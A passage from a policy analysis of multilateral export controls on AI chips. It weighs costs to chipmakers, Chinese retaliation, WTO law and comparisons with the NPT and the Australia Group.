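Nvidia has already suffered much of the loss. Huang says American policy forced the company to hand Huawei a Chinese market worth $50 billion. Reversing the policy might not bring all of that market back, because Beijing began encouraging companies to buy domestic chips before the H200 became available. Refusing to sell China the best chips would therefore cost the United States less now than in 2022, but a wider equipment ban would still cost the Netherlands and Japan a great deal.

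Equipment makers may be able to replace some of these sales. One account describes a worldwide shortage of chipmaking equipment, and Just Security argues that restrictions on China would leave more of ASML's machines for factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. As long as the shortage lasts, ASML can probably sell a machine meant for Shanghai to someone else, but it can't do the same with a contract to repair a machine already there. Replacing Chinese customers would also be harder if demand for chips fell.

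China can also retaliate against countries that adopt export controls. Its April 2026 regulations target only foreign laws that it considers improperly extraterritorial, but it has other ways to respond to controls that a country adopts under its own law. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its rules on lithography machines, China announced that it would require licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics. In October 2025 it blocked exports from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government intervened in the company's management. European carmakers soon warned of shortages. Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips, so a country can be vulnerable to China even if its own companies make the world's most advanced machines.

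The weapons groups rarely faced costs on this scale, because few of their members' important industries depended on buyers with suspected weapons programmes. A chip club could bear such costs more easily if its members shared them. But for now, European governments are preparing to protect one another from Washington. On 2 December the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" beside President Macron in Paris, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (2026). Macron called for European solidarity with any member state under economic pressure. Two days later Jetten said his cabinet would write to Congress, as the Dutch lower house had already done, according to Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026).

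### Acceptance by other countries

The NPT gave non-nuclear states something in exchange for renouncing nuclear weapons and accepting inspections. Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear energy and to take part in the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article VI requires all parties, including the nuclear powers, to pursue negotiations on disarmament. Many countries complain that the nuclear powers haven't kept their side of this bargain, but a supplier that refuses a sale can at least point to the buyer's promises.

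No similar bargain exists for AI. Most countries have never promised to give up any kind of AI model, and the leading AI states have not accepted treaty limits in return. Belfield expects a Secure Chips Agreement to attract the same complaint as the NPT, that it unfairly divides countries into those allowed a dangerous technology and those denied it. Large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent the restrictions. Belfield says the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to advanced chips, which a simple ban does not.

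Even with treaties behind them, the weapons groups needed years to win acceptance. During the negotiations for the Chemical Weapons Convention, non-aligned countries argued that its article on economic development would rule out barriers to the chemical trade. Members of the Australia Group replied that their controls supported the treaty's purpose. Brockmann describes a more cooperative atmosphere from the early 2000s, as the attacks of 11 September 2001 strengthened support for export controls. The worldwide duty to control exports came only in 2004, nearly two decades after the Australia Group first met.

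China's UN resolutions on peaceful uses have since revived the dispute. None of the Australia Group's 42 member states voted for any of them, but Brockmann thinks they drew wide support elsewhere because they appealed to developing countries with older complaints about sanctions and refused licences. A club that openly denied chips to China would give those countries another example of such restrictions.

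Trade law also gives less support to export controls on chips than to controls on nuclear material. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's main treaty on goods, generally forbids export bans and restrictive licensing. Article XXI makes exceptions for action a government considers necessary to protect its essential security, including one specifically for fissionable materials. It also allows action under the UN Charter to keep the peace, which helps to justify controls that the Security Council has required.

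WTO rules have no specific exception for AI chips. A government would have to argue that the trade supplied a military establishment, directly or indirectly, or that it was acting in time of war or another "emergency in international relations". In 2019 a WTO panel accepted Russia's use of the emergency clause to justify restrictions on goods from Ukraine, but held that panels could check whether an emergency existed. In 2022 another panel rejected the United States' use of the clause to defend its steel and aluminium tariffs. China filed a complaint about US chip controls three days after that ruling.

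The United States can block a ruling against it by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear new cases since December 2019. The Netherlands and Japan are less able to do this because the European Union, Japan and China all belong to an interim arrangement for deciding appeals. A Chinese complaint against Dutch or Japanese controls could therefore end in a binding decision. That gives both governments another reason to word their controls neutrally, as they did in 2023.

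A buyer can follow rules it considers unfair. If a Gulf company can't get enough comparable chips elsewhere, it may accept an inspection that its government dislikes. But the club would need countries such as Malaysia and Singapore to help more willingly, because their customs officers could catch smuggled servers. Officials who see the controls as an American effort to hold back China have little reason to search hard.

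### What each aim needs

| Premise | Denying chips to a named country | Supplying buyers that accept safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Members control at least one step that the target can't replace | Few comparable chips are available without safeguards |
| Chips matter like fissile material | More chips give a country a lasting advantage | The activities the club wants to inspect need many chips |
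| Shared purpose | Members agree on the target and on how far to hold it back | Members agree on which uses of AI to prevent |
| Affordable cost | Members can give up sales and withstand retaliation | Members and buyers can pay for inspections |
| Acceptance | Transit countries help to stop diversion | Buyers admit inspectors and keep their promises |

For a club focused on denying China chips, the technical premises are fairly sound at present. China still lacks EUV machines and enough advanced memory, and extra chips remain useful even as algorithms improve. The greater risks to such a club are that its members will disagree about China or refuse to accept the cost. These risks reinforce each other, since a government that sees little danger in a sale has less reason to give up the income.

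Members of a club focused on safeguards could keep selling to most customers, so they would lose less money, and they could offer buyers something in return for cooperating. Huawei's low output also helps the club for now, because Huawei can't meet demand in China and has few chips to offer foreign buyers who want to avoid inspections. The proposal is weakest in comparing chips to fissile material, because inspectors can look for a training run that uses 50,000 chips but would have little chance of finding a dangerous model running on eight.
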